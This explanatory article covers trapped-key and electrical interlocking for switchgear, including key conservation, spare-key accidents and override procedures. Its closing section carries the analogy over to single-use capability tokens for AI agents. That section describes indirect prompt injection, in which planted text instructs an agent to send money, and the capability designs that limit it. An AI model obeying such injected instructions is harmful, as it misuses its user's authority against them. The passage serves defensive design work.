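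A Petri net is a standard way to draw such a system. It has circles, called places, and markers that move between them. The markers are usually called tokens, but they are unrelated to software permissions. In a drawing of a key scheme, each key is a marker, and the locks and people's hands are the places. A bar between the circles stands for an action, such as taking key C from the earthing switch, which can happen only if the right markers are in the places leading to it. Under the conservation rule, the places belonging to one key always hold one marker in total.

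Electrical engineers have also used Petri nets for switching sequences that do not involve keys. *Design and verification of concurrent switching sequences with Petri nets* (De Sá and Paiva, 1990) models a tightly linked set of automatic sequences for distribution substations and uses properties of the nets to prove facts about the sequences. *Petri net-based modeling of switching arrangements and simulation* (Liao, Zhang and Jiang, 2005) studies which arrangements of switches can be reached under a substation's safety rules. The international standard *Analysis techniques for dependability* (IEC, 2012) gives guidance on using Petri nets to analyse reliability and safety.

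The number of combinations doubles with every device, so twenty devices have more than a million. A computer can still search that many easily, but someone working by hand would do better with the backward proof, which needs only two more steps for each machine added to the chain.

### Why the sequence must also work backwards

To restore service, the operator follows the table from bottom to top. The operator shuts and locks the doors, returns all three door keys, takes key C to the earthing switch, opens the switch, and continues up the table to the breaker. In Castell's own systems, as described in its *HV/LV/MV Switchgear*, power likewise returns only after all the access keys are back and the sequence has run in reverse.

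Restoring power needs at least as much protection as gaining access, because a missed step could leave a person, a tool or a closed earthing switch in the circuit when the power comes on. This explains National Grid's requirement, mentioned earlier, that interlocking must be effective in both directions.

A scheme can easily satisfy only half of this. An ordinary bolt lock on a door, for example, controls entry but not the return to service, because someone can remove its key while the door is open. That would make the first step of the proof false.

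With the correct locks, the keys also enforce the order in which steps are reversed, without any extra parts, because the key that permits a step has to be returned before the previous step can be undone. Electrical interlocking doesn't do this automatically. Its designer specifies separate conditions for closing and opening a switch, and can get one set right and forget the other.

### Sequences that are stricter than necessary

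The same National Grid specification of 2018 requires a scheme, where reasonably practicable, to provide "the maximum operational flexibility" and not to impose fixed sequences unnecessarily. Some sequences are physically necessary, such as opening the breaker before the isolator, which must not open under load. Others merely reflect the way someone drew the scheme.

Kirk Key Interlock Company describes two schemes for a circuit in which an isolator feeds four breakers, B, C, D and E. All four must be locked open before the isolator can move. In the first scheme, each breaker has its own key, and an exchange box releases the isolator's key once it holds all four. The operator can lock the breakers open in any of the 24 possible orders. The second scheme has no exchange box. The operator gets a key from a supervisor and puts it into breaker E, which releases a key for D, and so on through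 C to B, which releases the isolator's key. The operator must therefore lock the breakers open in the order E, D, C, B.

Both schemes prevent the isolator from moving under load. The difference is clearer during maintenance, when the isolator is locked open and technicians want to operate a breaker to test it. With the box, they take whichever breaker key they need, but the chain returns the keys in the order B, C, D, E, so somebody who wants to test only E has to unlock the other three first.

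A fixed chain can still be better when the order matters for another reason. Sentric Safety Group mentions process plants that must shut down in the same order every time. The supervisor's key is also useful, since nobody can start without permission. It proves only that the supervisor handed it over, not that any switch is in a particular position.

An awkward scheme can also reduce safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards specification tells designers to consider how easy a scheme is to use, so that operators have less reason to defeat it. National Grid requires exchange boxes to be in convenient positions for the site's normal switching. An operator who has to cross a substation five times to open one door will probably be tempted to bypass the scheme with spare keys.

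### How a badly drawn scheme can deadlock

A scheme deadlocks when every key that would allow the next step is trapped behind that same step. Suppose a transformer has a supply at each end, with an isolator on each. One engineer specifies that isolator 1 must not open until isolator 2 is locked open. Another, working from the other end, specifies that isolator 2 must not open until isolator 1 is locked open. The keys follow these two rules:

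| Device | Key it needs before it can open | Key it releases when locked open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolator 1 | Y | X |
| Isolator 2 | X | Y |

In normal service both isolators are closed, with key X trapped in isolator 1 and key Y trapped in isolator 2. Neither isolator can be opened, because each requires the key that is trapped in the other until the other opens. The remedy is to let each isolator open independently and use an exchange box that releases a door key only when both X and Y are inserted.

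A safety check alone would not find this mistake, because the only possible state has both isolators closed and the doors locked, so nobody can be hurt by opening a door. The designer must also check that the system can reach the wanted state, with both isolators open and the door open. The Bureau of Indian Standards requires a key transfer plan for every system, which is a drawing that shows the devices and the sequences in which people operate them. Tracing each sequence on that plan, key by key, from normal service to the open door would reveal the circle before anyone buys the locks.

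In a purely mechanical scheme, an operator who can turn a key or move a handle can also move it back. Anyone who reaches a dead end halfway through a sequence can therefore retrace the steps to normal service, provided that no key is lost or broken. Likewise, if two crews each hold a key that the other needs, they are stuck only until one crew gives way and takes its key back.

Some steps do not run backwards so easily, and these need more care:

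- *Releases that need power.* In Kirk's scheme for a capacitor bank, a timed-delay unit holds the key for the earthing switch. If an electrician connected the unit to the circuit that the breaker disconnects, opening the breaker would cut the unit's power and the key would stay where it was.
- *Keys on the wrong side of a door.* In normal service the door keys are in the exchange box. If somebody mounted the box inside the room, the last person to lock up would leave no way back in.
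- *Lost keys.* If D2 falls down a drain, the box cannot release C, and the breaker stays open until someone finds the key or obtains a replacement.

In all three cases the scheme fails in a safe condition, but the operators still need to run the plant. Kirk Key Interlock Company's manual warns users not to force a lock with several cylinders unless the correct key is fully inserted in every one, which suggests that some users have tried to force these locks without all the keys in place.

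## Keeping the number of keys fixed

An extra key removes the interlock's protection even though every lock still works normally, whereas a missing key stops the work. Safety therefore depends on the number of keys, which nobody can determine by inspecting the equipment.

### Two supplies, three breakers and two keys

Many switchboards have two supplies. Each supply feeds its own busbar (a metal bar that powers several circuits) through an incoming breaker. A third breaker, the coupler, can join the two busbars. In normal service, both incoming breakers are closed and the coupler is open. If one supply fails, the operator opens its breaker and closes the coupler so that the other supply feeds both busbars. The three breakers must never all be closed at once, because that would connect the supplies in parallel.

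The usual solution, according to Schneider Electric's *How do key interlocks work?*, is to fit three identical locks and provide two keys. A breaker can close only when a key is trapped in its lock. GE's *Automatic Transfer (Throwover) Equipment* describes the same arrangement and adds that a lock without a key keeps its breaker "trip-free", so the mechanism cannot hold the contacts closed.

| Closed breakers | Keys trapped | Result |
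|---|---|---|
| Both incoming breakers | 2 | Each supply feeds its own busbar |
| One incoming breaker and the coupler | 2 | One supply feeds both busbars |
| One breaker or none | 1 or 0 | At least one busbar is dead |
| All three | 3 | The supplies are joined |

Three breakers have eight combinations of open and closed. Two keys allow seven of them and rule out only the last row.

Having only two keys means a short interruption when the supply is switched over. To get a key for the coupler, the operator has to lock an incoming breaker open, and its busbar stays dead until the coupler closes. GE also sells automatic equipment that can avoid this interruption by joining the supplies for a moment, which the two-key scheme does not allow. That equipment may also include a relay to check that the supplies' voltages are in step.

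A third key would make the last row possible, and switchboards often arrive with one. In *switchgear key interlocks, which is true?*, a thread on a forum for electrical testers, electrolyte (2015) asked about an exam question in which a board like this comes with a key in each of its three locks. People who replied disagreed on whether the factory had made a mistake. One technician explained that testers use the extra key to close all three breakers and measure the resistance from end to end, then remove a key before they energise the board. The locks are otherwise the same during the test and in normal service.

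### At most as many closed devices as keys

The same reasoning works for any number of devices. Suppose *n* devices have identical locks, each of which traps one key while its device is closed, and there are *k* keys. Every key is either in the lock of a closed device or somewhere else, so

*closed devices + keys elsewhere = k*,

and no more than *k* devices can be closed at once. With *n* keys the locks prevent nothing, and with none, nothing can close.

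The simplest useful case is one key for two locks. TLC Direct's wiring guidance lists "a system of locks with a single transferable key" as one way to stop a standby generator from running in parallel with the mains. Siemens' *Interlocking of molded case circuit breakers* applies the same idea to a group of breakers, leaving one key in the group and locking the others away.

The rule limits how many devices can be closed, but not which ones. That is enough for two supplies and a coupler, but not for the four-section switchboard described earlier, which has four incoming breakers and three couplers. If all seven locks were identical, four keys, or even three, would let an operator close incoming breakers 1 and 2 and the coupler between them, connecting two supplies in parallel. Two keys would prevent this, but then only two of the four supplies could run at once.

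Kirk Key Interlock Company therefore gives each incoming breaker its own key code, the cut that makes a key fit only its own locks, and each coupler accepts only the keys of the two incoming breakers beside it. The scheme needs "four keys, and only four keys". When all four sections are joined, the three closed couplers have trapped three keys, each from an incoming breaker that is now locked open, so at most one breaker can supply the whole group. Likewise, at most one breaker can supply a group of two or three neighbouring sections joined by couplers.

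### Locks that accept several keys

A coupler that accepts either neighbour's key needs an unusual lock, which Kirk calls an "apartment" cylinder. Castell's *Switchgear Control Using Trapped Key Interlocking* (2022) calls the technique blanking and describes the lock as part-coded.

Castell's codes are short strings of characters. A lock marked A_ ("A blank") ignores the second character, so it accepts any two-character key that begins with A. In the scheme described earlier for three incoming supplies and two couplers, the incoming breakers have keys AA, AB and BB, and the couplers have locks A_ and _B. Key AB, from the middle supply, fits both couplers, while each of the other keys fits only the coupler next to its supply. Without part-coding, the designer might need an exchange box to exchange the key from either adjacent supply for a coupler key. Castell says that blanking saves locks,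 keys and boxes, though it does not suit every switchboard.

A part-coded lock can also accept keys that its designer never considered. Sentric Safety Group's *FS Keys* lists 44,135 codes for one Castell range, all those of up to three characters drawn from the ten digits and every letter except O (35 + 35² + 35³). Lock A_ accepts the 35 two-character codes that start with A. If a contractor later installs a machine with key AC on the same site, that key will close the coupler, even though no two keys share a code. The owner therefore has to reserve all 35 codes for that switchboard, including those it does not use.

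Keys can also be part-coded. Castell sells part-master keys, which fit a whole family of locks, and master keys, which fit every lock on the site. A master key works as a spare key for every interlock scheme there, although it can defeat only one lock at a time. Castell has a separate range for sites that forbid master keys, such as National Grid's.

### How makers and owners keep codes apart

Having many codes does not by itself prevent repeats. If Castell assigned its 44,135 codes at random, a site would have an even chance of a duplicate once it had about 250 of them. Another manufacturer, Fortress, has more than 200,000 codes, according to Fortress Safety's *The New Edition of ISO 14119*. If those were assigned at random, a site would have an even chance of a duplicate at about 530.

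Makers therefore keep registers. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *KIRK Interlock Terminology* (2022) explains that an order has to name the end user because the company assigns codes by user and keeps records to limit duplication at each location. Those records go back to 1945, according to Sentric Safety Group (2025). Fortress has a similar database.

A register prevents duplicate keys only if orders go through it. Cemex UK's *Captive Key Interlocks* (2018), a safety alert, describes new machinery fitted with Fortress locks that the contractor had bought from a wholesaler. During commissioning, staff found a spare key, then discovered that the new keys also opened other interlocks around the site. The wholesaler stocked only a limited number of codes. If it had stocked twenty, for example, six random purchases would more likely than not have included a repeat. Cemex UK told its sites to use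 the range without master keys, to compare the serial numbers of their locks and keys, and to give those numbers to contractors quoting for new interlocks. When the company later declared an amnesty for spare and master keys, it learned that another site had duplicates.

Labels help people keep track of the keys they have. National Grid requires each interlock key to be engraved with a reference that is unique within the substation and, where appropriate, includes the number of the switch where the key normally stays. Each place for a key must carry that key's reference. A person who finds a loose key can then work out where it belongs, although the engraving does not stop the key from fitting the wrong lock.

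### Surplus keys at commissioning

New schemes often start with too many keys, because an installer has to turn each lock while fitting it. Kirk supplies its brass locks with a key in every cylinder. The breaker-to-doors sequence in the previous section uses six keys, each of which fits two locks, so with brass locks it would arrive with twelve keys, and somebody would have to remove six before it was safe. Kirk's stainless steel systems come with the exact number of keys needed unless the customer orders extra ones for installation.

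Some breaker locks come with even more keys. Schneider Electric's *What would be the solution of Interlocking with 2 incomers* covers two incoming breakers and a coupler, whose three locks have different codes and come with two identical keys each. The owner puts one spare key from each incoming breaker somewhere inaccessible and joins the remaining four keys on two soldered rings, each holding one incoming breaker's key and one coupler key. While an incoming breaker holds its key, the coupler key on the same ring cannot reach the coupler. The two rings therefore act as two keys, and cutting one open changes the safety setting.

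Two accidents show what one surplus key can do when a single key should either run a machine or open its guard:

- WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 251* concerns a worker who was seriously injured at a block-making machine. Investigators found one key in the guard's lock and another in the start switch, so the machine could run with its guard open.
- At a concrete works in Frome, Somerset, a conveyor crushed a maintenance fitter to death in October 2016. LRB Consulting's *Captive Key duplicate leads to Interlock guard bypass* attributes the death to a spare key, which gave access to the guarded enclosure while the machinery still had power. His supervisor had authorised the job and issued a permit that day. The company, CPM Group, received a £660,000 fine.

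Cemex UK wants every spare key destroyed. Kirk Key Interlock Company also lets authorised staff keep spares instead, but they may give one to an operator only if the corresponding key has been destroyed. Keeping a spare shortens the delay after a key breaks, but someone may have to refuse it to hurried colleagues for decades. Destroying spares seems better wherever the plant can wait for a replacement.

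### Replacing a key that may still exist

Makers place some restrictions on ordering new keys. Kirk Key Interlock Company requires a signed release form and authorisation from the user to whom it assigned the code. Castell's *Key Disclaimer* (2024), which buyers of spares must sign, warns that a spare key can expose people to the hazard the interlock should prevent, and asks users to control and document its movements. Schneider Electric is stricter where each device has only one lock. Its *Can you order two keys for a Kirk Key interlock setup* rules out a second key because having more than one "defeats the entire purpose".

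 A signature shows who asked for a key, but it cannot show that the old one is gone.

Keeping the number of keys fixed matters most when a key is lost, because the lost key still exists. Suppose key D2 falls down a drain, a manager issues a spare, and a cleaner later finds the original. One key can then sit in the exchange box while someone uses the other to open a door. Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks' *Management of Operational Keys* (2023), a procedure for substation keys in general, requires staff to search for a lost key, report it and record the loss permanently against the holder's name before anyone issues a replacement. A recovered key must go back to the administrator. This keeps the register accurate, but both keys are in circulation until the finder hands in the original.

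Changing the code is safer than ordering a duplicate key, because the old key then fits nothing. APC's *Missing Kirk Key, how do I order replacement key?* says the company no longer supplies duplicates, so customers have to replace the whole lock kit. Every lock that shares the code has to be changed, which means all three in the two-supply scheme. The cheapest precaution may be a key that is harder to lose. Sentric Safety Group sells one that it says will not fall through standard floor grating.

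### Two sites that become one

Codes can also collide when nobody has lost or copied a key. Suppose a company buys the factory next door and combines the two maintenance crews. Each factory has 200 different codes, but the maker assigned them to separate users and could have used the same code at both. If the maker had drawn each factory's codes at random from Castell's 44,135, the chance of at least one shared code would be about 60%. Part-coded locks would increase that chance.

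The locks on both sites are as good as they were the day before, but a key from one factory can now easily reach a lock in the other. The new owner has to compare the two registers and change any shared codes before the crews start carrying keys between the buildings. The owner also has to change any matching engravings, since two keys marked A1 could confuse people even if their cuts differ.

### A copy that no register records

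A locksmith can copy a key without the maker's form. According to Fortress Safety, the current ISO standard on interlocks requires keys that are not easy to reproduce. Sentric Safety Group, a manufacturer, claims that the design of Kirk's stainless steel keys prevents duplication, but even a hard-to-copy design only makes copying slower or more expensive.

The owner would also struggle to detect the copy. In normal service an inspector can walk round the plant and confirm that every key on the plan is in its lock. This would reveal a missing key but not an extra one in somebody's toolbox, so it can't confirm that the scheme still has the fixed number of keys of each code that it needs.

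TSASK describes the key in such a system as "the only one specific to the system". Examining the key or its lock cannot confirm this. A physical key can be in only one place at a time, but whether it is the only one depends on the maker having kept its register, the installer having removed surplus keys, and the owner having controlled every replacement since.

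## Overrides, failures and the move to electrical interlocking

An interlock scheme depends on the equipment working and being connected as the drawings show. Otherwise, the scheme can block the repair. Energy Queensland's *Standard for Interlocking* (2023), the state electricity distributor's rules for its substations, gives an example. On some switchboards, the door to a cable compartment stays locked until the earthing switch is closed, and the earthing switch will not close until a voltage detector confirms that the cable is dead. The detector takes its reading through a capacitor inside the compartment. If the capacitor fails, the earthing switch cannot close, so nobody can open the door to replace the capacitor.

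Both rules are sensible, and the scheme works until that part breaks. The standard's remedy is to connect a wire across the contact that permits the earthing switch to close. This removes every electrical condition on the switch, including those that still work. For newer detectors that can report their own faults, the standard allows the earthing switch to close on a detector fault only if all the other conditions are met, which seems much safer.

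A change to the network can cause the same problem. When a transformer fails, Energy Queensland can connect a mobile one in its place. The interlocks there may still require signals from switches at the far end of a line that is no longer part of the circuit. Writing and testing new logic would take too long in an emergency, so the standard suggests giving each circuit a control that bypasses only the far-end conditions.

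The standard allows a bypass only for repairs and unusual arrangements created by temporary equipment, although it also mentions testing as a reason to need one. In a trapped-key scheme, the equivalent of the wire is a spare key, or a spanner to take the lock off the machine.

### How National Grid controls an override

National Grid's *National Safety Instruction 1 and Guidance Operational and Safety Switching* (issue 12, 2025) treats defeating an interlock as potentially high-risk switching because it removes the built-in safeguards. Only a senior authorised person may defeat an interlock, and only when instructed by a control person, who directs switching on the network. For most switching, the control person instructs an authorised person.

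Inside a zone that is already isolated, one senior person is enough. Elsewhere, where nearby equipment may be live, the job needs two people with special authority for it:

1. The control person gives both people the same instruction, but begins the second person's copy with the words "To accompany and check".
2. Each of them looks at the equipment to confirm that the substation is arranged as they agreed with the control person.
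3. The senior person makes sure that everybody else is clear of the area.
4. The second person tells the senior person that they are at the correct equipment. The guidance adds that this "is not a passive role".
5. When both are sure that there is no danger, the senior person operates the equipment while the second person watches and checks.

Two people working from the same wrong drawing can make the same mistake, so it is a good idea for both to inspect the equipment itself. They may also notice hazards the interlock was not designed to detect, such as a ladder against a busbar. Unlike the interlock, however, an inspection depends on people paying attention.

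National Grid requires the same two-person procedure for operating equipment locally outside an isolated zone if the equipment has no interlock. This is consistent, since equipment with a defeated interlock is no better protected than equipment without one.

National Grid's 2018 specification requires each electrically interlocked isolator or earthing switch to have its own override, which staff can use without disturbing the wiring. It suggests a push-button or a self-resetting switch, whereas a wire across two terminals would keep the interlock disabled until someone removed it. Each override must have a lock, either one unique to that override or a safety padlock.

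Energy Queensland likewise says that a separate override key for each scheme would be safer than one for a larger area, because each key could bypass only its own scheme. The company does not allow anyone to defeat all of a substation's interlocks at once. In its newest substations, which send interlocking signals over a data network, it prefers bypass controls on the operator's screen to key switches. Written switching procedures would govern the use of the on-screen controls.

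### How key schemes wear out

Energy Queensland lists four problems with keys: damage from age, incorrect use, stiff mechanisms and loss. Dust can also cause problems, and ISO's 2024 standard on machine interlocks has a separate clause on how dust affects trapped-key locks. The table adds extra keys and outdated drawings, the two problems that are hardest to notice. The signs it lists follow from how the locks work.

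| Failure | Sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff lock | The key needs force to turn | Work stops, or somebody forces the lock |
| Bent bolt or sagging door | The bolt misses its recess, or the door needs lifting before it will lock | Work usually stops |
| Lost key | A lock is empty when the plan shows a key in it | Work stops |
| Worn lock | The key comes out while the machine is in the wrong position | An unsafe step becomes possible |
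| Extra key | Two keys with the same mark are in use at once | An unsafe step becomes possible |
| Outdated drawings | The site has a switch, cable or door that is not on the plan | The sequence may leave a supply connected |

Operators soon report a failure that stops the work, but they have no reason to report a worn lock or an extra key, because either one makes the work easier. To find a worn lock, an inspector has to attempt the forbidden move while the equipment is de-energised, for example by trying to remove the key with the switch closed. Repeating the correct sequence would only show that the lock permits what it should.

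Extra keys can go unnoticed even when a company is looking for them. Cemex UK sent its sites an alert about duplicate keys in early May 2018. The site mentioned in the previous section reported its duplicates only when an amnesty made everyone check again. The company praised the staff for coming forward but questioned whether its sites were acting on its alerts.

Failures that stop work can also become dangerous because, like an awkward scheme, they tempt people to bypass the locks.

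Drawings can go out of date without anyone noticing. If the labels on site don't match the operating diagram, National Grid requires everyone involved to agree on which equipment is meant before switching, using temporary labels if necessary, and then to correct the permanent labels and the diagram. This prevents people from operating the wrong switch, but it does not add a missing lock.

### Accidents in which people got past the safeguards

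The death of a maintenance fitter at the concrete works in Somerset, described in the previous section, is the clearest official case involving a trapped-key system. Agg-Net's *CPM Group fined £660,000 following death of worker*, a trade-press report of the hearing, and Occupational Health & Safety's *British Manufacturer Fined in Machine Guarding Case* (2018) both say that the Health and Safety Executive found a spare key when it inspected the site after the accident. Neither says that the fitter had used it, so LRB Consulting went further than this evidence when it attributed his death to the key.

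According to Agg-Net, the investigation found that other spare keys were easily accessible and that people commonly entered dangerous areas while machines were running. Nobody had checked the required precautions before the job began, and the company's procedures for safe maintenance were not consistently understood or applied. Removing that one spare key might not have saved the fitter, since people there routinely bypassed the interlocks. The inspector still advised: "There should not be any spare keys to captive key systems."

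Other accidents show further ways past a safeguard, although the reports do not mention trapped keys:

- *Going round it.* In August 2021 a 1.6-tonne concrete weight crushed a worker at a cement bagging plant in Gloucestershire. According to HSE's *Cement company fined £1 million after father crushed*, a press release from the Health and Safety Executive, people had routinely removed a section of the perimeter fence. A good lock on the gate would not have helped.
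- *Defeating it.* An employee of a food company lost an arm in an industrial mixer, and the company was fined £858,000. The trade magazine's headline, in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Worker loses arm following defeating of interlock* (2023), gives the cause.
- *Leaving it broken.* In a Queensland mine, a worker got out of a light vehicle to open a barricade. The vehicle rolled back, hit the worker with its open door and continued for about 100 metres. It had an interlock between its brakes and its door switches, but earlier damage to a door switch had disabled the interlock, according to the first observations of Resources Safety & Health Queensland (2022).

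All these cases became known because someone was hurt, so they cannot show how often people bypass interlocks without an accident or how many accidents the interlocks prevented.

### What the ISO standards require

Under the international standards for machinery, designers must expect people to try to defeat interlocks. In the final draft of its 2024 standard, ISO defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock so that someone uses the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend. Readily available objects include uncontrolled spare keys and master keys, as well as the coins and adhesive tape mentioned earlier. A designer therefore has to account for the possible misuse of a spare key in a supervisor's drawer, even though someone else would be misusing it.

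The published standard has a clause on reducing the motivation to defeat an interlock and an annex on assessing that motivation. It sets extra measures for trapped-key systems, covering how firmly a lock retains its key and how easily somebody could reproduce the key. It also covers escape, auxiliary and emergency releases for locked guards. These give people an official way to open a stuck guard, which should reduce their reason to improvise one.

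Annex K contains the requirements specific to trapped keys. It is normative, so a design must meet them to comply with the standard. According to Fortress Safety, the annex requires clear marks on locks and keys, and key coding that prevents two devices from sharing a key by accident. ISO/TS 19837, the specification that Annex K replaced, also included failure analysis, in which designers work out how each part could fail and what would follow. To support this analysis, one of its annexes listed typical failures of trapped-key systems.

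These standards apply to guards on machinery. Electricity companies also write their own detailed rules for high-voltage switching, and some now prefer electrical interlocks.

### Why Energy Queensland limits new key interlocks

An electrical interlock uses contacts or sensors to detect the position of each switch, and a circuit or controller blocks any unsafe movement. Energy Queensland still has key interlocks on some older switchboards, but it allows new ones only for controlling access to equipment and at the boundary with a customer's network.

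The main reason is remote control. The company expects more of its switches to have motors that staff can operate from a distance. With a key scheme, someone would then have to travel to the substation and carry the keys from lock to lock, or remote control might bypass the keys. For example, a lock that blocks only the hand-operated mechanism does not stop a motor that drives the switch by another route.

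National Grid's specification deals with this by requiring power-operated switchgear to check its interlocks automatically whenever an operation begins, wherever the command comes from, including automatic switching equipment.

Electrical interlocks can also test conditions that keys cannot. On an ordinary feeder (a circuit that carries power out of the substation), Energy Queensland requires proof that the circuit is dead before the earthing switch can close, whereas a key can show only that the switches are in the right positions. On lines with communication links to every end and no connections to other lines, each substation also signals to the others whether its end is isolated and earthed. The local earthing switch cannot close until the far end is isolated, which would be impractical to enforce with a key if the substations were fifty miles apart. If the link fails, the scheme drops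 the far-end condition, and staff can still operate the local equipment.

Changing the rules is also easier, since engineers can reconfigure a controller instead of replacing locks or wiring, but they still have to test the change. Energy Queensland advises against putting interlocks in the relays that detect network faults, because any change to the interlocks would mean retesting all the fault protection as well.

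The exception for customers makes sense because two organisations may not share a control system. On Energy Queensland's mobile transformer, the high-voltage earthing switches cannot operate until the customer gives permission through a key interlock and the main breaker is open. National Grid also exchanges keys with other companies, where reasonably practical, when one has made equipment safe for the other to work on. It records the keys it receives and locks them in a safe. The company holding the key then controls something that both companies can see.

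### When the signal disappears

An electrical interlock depends on power and wiring, so its designer has to decide what should happen when either fails. Energy Queensland found a mistake of this kind in one of its own switchboard designs. The interlock was supposed to prevent any breaker from closing while the earthing switch on its busbar was closed:

1. Closing the earthing switch sent power to a relay, a switch operated by an electrical signal.
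2. The powered relay opened a contact in the closing circuit of each breaker, so the breakers could not close.
3. If the relay lost its supply, its contacts stayed shut. A breaker that still had power could then close onto the earthed busbar, provided that its other conditions were met.

Each panel had its own fuse, so the relay could fail while the breakers still worked. The risk was greater in a newer type of substation, where parts of the switchboard were in separate buildings, because each building had its own power supply.

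The first design let the breakers close when there was no signal, so the correction was to reverse the signal. The relay now receives power only while the earthing switch is open, and the breakers can close only while the relay has power. A blown fuse or a broken wire therefore keeps the breakers from closing. A trapped-key breaker already follows this safer rule, because it cannot close without its key.

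If the wire to a position contact breaks, the controller keeps receiving the same reading even when the switch moves. Energy Queensland therefore requires controllers to use two contacts that give opposite readings, where the switch has them, and to check for a discrepancy. It also forbids inferring one position from the absence of another. Some breakers slide out of their cubicles and have separate service and test positions, so a breaker that is not in the service position could be in the test position or between the two.

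Controls, Drives & Automation describes another way a fault in machine guards can stay hidden, when the gате switches are wired in series and one safety relay monitors them all. Each gate should interrupt two circuits when it opens. If a short circuit stops gate 1 from interrupting one of them, the relay detects the fault and prevents the machine from restarting. But if somebody then opens and closes gate 2, which interrupts both circuits correctly, the relay resets and no longer shows the fault at gate 1. A second short circuit at gate 1 could then let the machine run with that gate open.

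With several gates that people open often, the relay's ability to detect such faults can fall to zero. The magazine suggests using a separate relay for every gate, switches that diagnose their own faults, or a trapped-key system in which one electrical switch releases the keys for all the gates.

### Where keys still have an advantage

Mechanical locks work without power or wiring, so a broken wire cannot make a closed switch look open. Kirk Key Interlock Company's *Trapped Key Interlock Safety Systems* explains that only electro-mechanical locks need circuits between the machines. The company also calls mechanical interlocks difficult to defeat when properly installed, but this assumes that nobody has a spare key.

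Another advantage is that people can see where the keys are. An operator at a switchboard can see that the coupler will not close because it has no key. The conditions of an electrical interlock are inside a cabinet or a controller, so Energy Queensland requires a logic diagram for every circuit and suggests listing the conditions on the operating diagram. Even the displayed position of a switch may be unreliable. Equipment is marked "Do Not Believe Indication" when someone has switched off the supply to its position signals, and National Grid's control staff have to check for this marking before giving switching instructions.

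A mistaken override can also affect more equipment in an electrical scheme than in a trapped-key scheme, where a spare key can defeat only one lock at a time. In Energy Queensland's newest substations, one digital message about a switch's position may serve several purposes. A technician who falsifies that message to bypass one interlock could disable the interlock on another circuit, disconnect a healthy circuit, or cut off a whole section of busbar. The standard therefore recommends bypassing the interlock at its final output, where the change affects only the intended switch.

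If an electronic interlock fails, Energy Queensland relies on its written switching procedures, and if those fail too, on switchgear that can contain an arc and vent the hot gas away from people. The manufacturers that supply its controllers do not build them to the Australian standards for safety-related electronics. If a circuit breaker's controller fails, the design still lets staff operate the breaker with push-buttons on its front, which bypass the interlocks.

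## What a single-use capability token is and how it is checked

An electrical interlock replaces the key with signals that a controller reads. A capability token is also data, but a program must hold the token and present it before it can act, as an operator does with a key. Computer scientists developed capabilities decades before AI agents existed, and a program could normally use one any number of times. Single use is an extra condition, and most of the difficulty is in enforcing it.

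### Capabilities and the confused deputy

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first capability systems, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a computer that runs many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Every entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and stated what the computation could do with it, for example read it but not write to it. A supervisor program kept the lists, so a computation could not add an entry on its own.

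The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy* and calls his account "nearly true". A compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

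The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. In a capability system, the user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. The capability identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to that file.

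An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with its user's authority while reading web pages and messages that strangers wrote. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, one of these texts contains an instruction, such as to send money. If the agent follows it, the bank receives a request with valid credentials. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) points out that the attacker does not need to bypass any authorisation check, because the agent already has the authority.

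### How a capability differs from other credentials

Most software decides whether to act on a request by checking who sent it. A password establishes an identity, and a role gives that identity a set of permissions. A standing API credential is a string that a program sends with every call to a service, often for months. Each of these lets a misdirected agent do far more than its current task requires.

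| Basis of the check | What the gate learns | What a misdirected agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Which user is asking | Anything that user may do |
| Role | Which group the agent belongs to | Anything that group may do |
| Standing API credential | That somebody once approved access | Any call the credential covers, until it expires |
| Single-use capability token | That the issuer approved one action on one resource | That action, once |

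*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for power that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to doors that open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. A role gives an agent this kind of authority. The agent asks to delete a database, and the system looks up whether it may. An agent using an API credential has to send it with the call, but it sends the same string with every call, so doing so doesn't select a particular power.

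Shorter lifetimes and limits on the number of calls reduce the damage, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that these measures cannot distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limits.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a framework for controlling agents in which the model has no credentials for databases or payment services. The model can only propose an action. A separate program carries out the action if it comes with a signed token, which includes an expiry time and a hash of the action (a short fingerprint computed from its details). A token for one payment therefore does not work for a different payment.

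Capabilities also avoid the need for a list of everyone who may use a resource, which is hard to keep up to date when agents start and stop all day. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) prefers capabilities because a service can check the token and its limits without knowing the agent beforehand.

### Two ways to make a token unforgeable

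In the 1966 design, a computation could not forge a capability because the supervisor controlled the memory that held it. When a token travels between computers, the gate receives only bits, which anyone can send. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2025), a draft internet standard for giving applications limited access to people's accounts, describes two kinds of token that solve this problem.

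A *reference token* is a string that the gate looks up. The issuer generates a long random number and stores it in a table beside the permission it stands for. The number carries no information, so the token is secure only if nobody can guess it. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years to try half of them. The Castell range of trapped keys described earlier has 44,135 codes, which the same computer could try in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. That is enough for a physical lock because each attempt requires a cut piece of metal.

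A *self-encoded token* carries the permission in its own text, which the issuer protects with a digital signature. For the deletion in the first section, the text might contain these fields:

- Action: delete
- Resource: the database `orders_2024`
- Holder: agent 17
- Expires: 14:05
- Identifier: a number that no other token has

The issuer combines this text with a secret number, its private key, to compute the signature. The gate has the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. If the agent changes `orders_2024` to `customers`, the signature no longer matches the text, and the agent cannot compute a new one without the private key.

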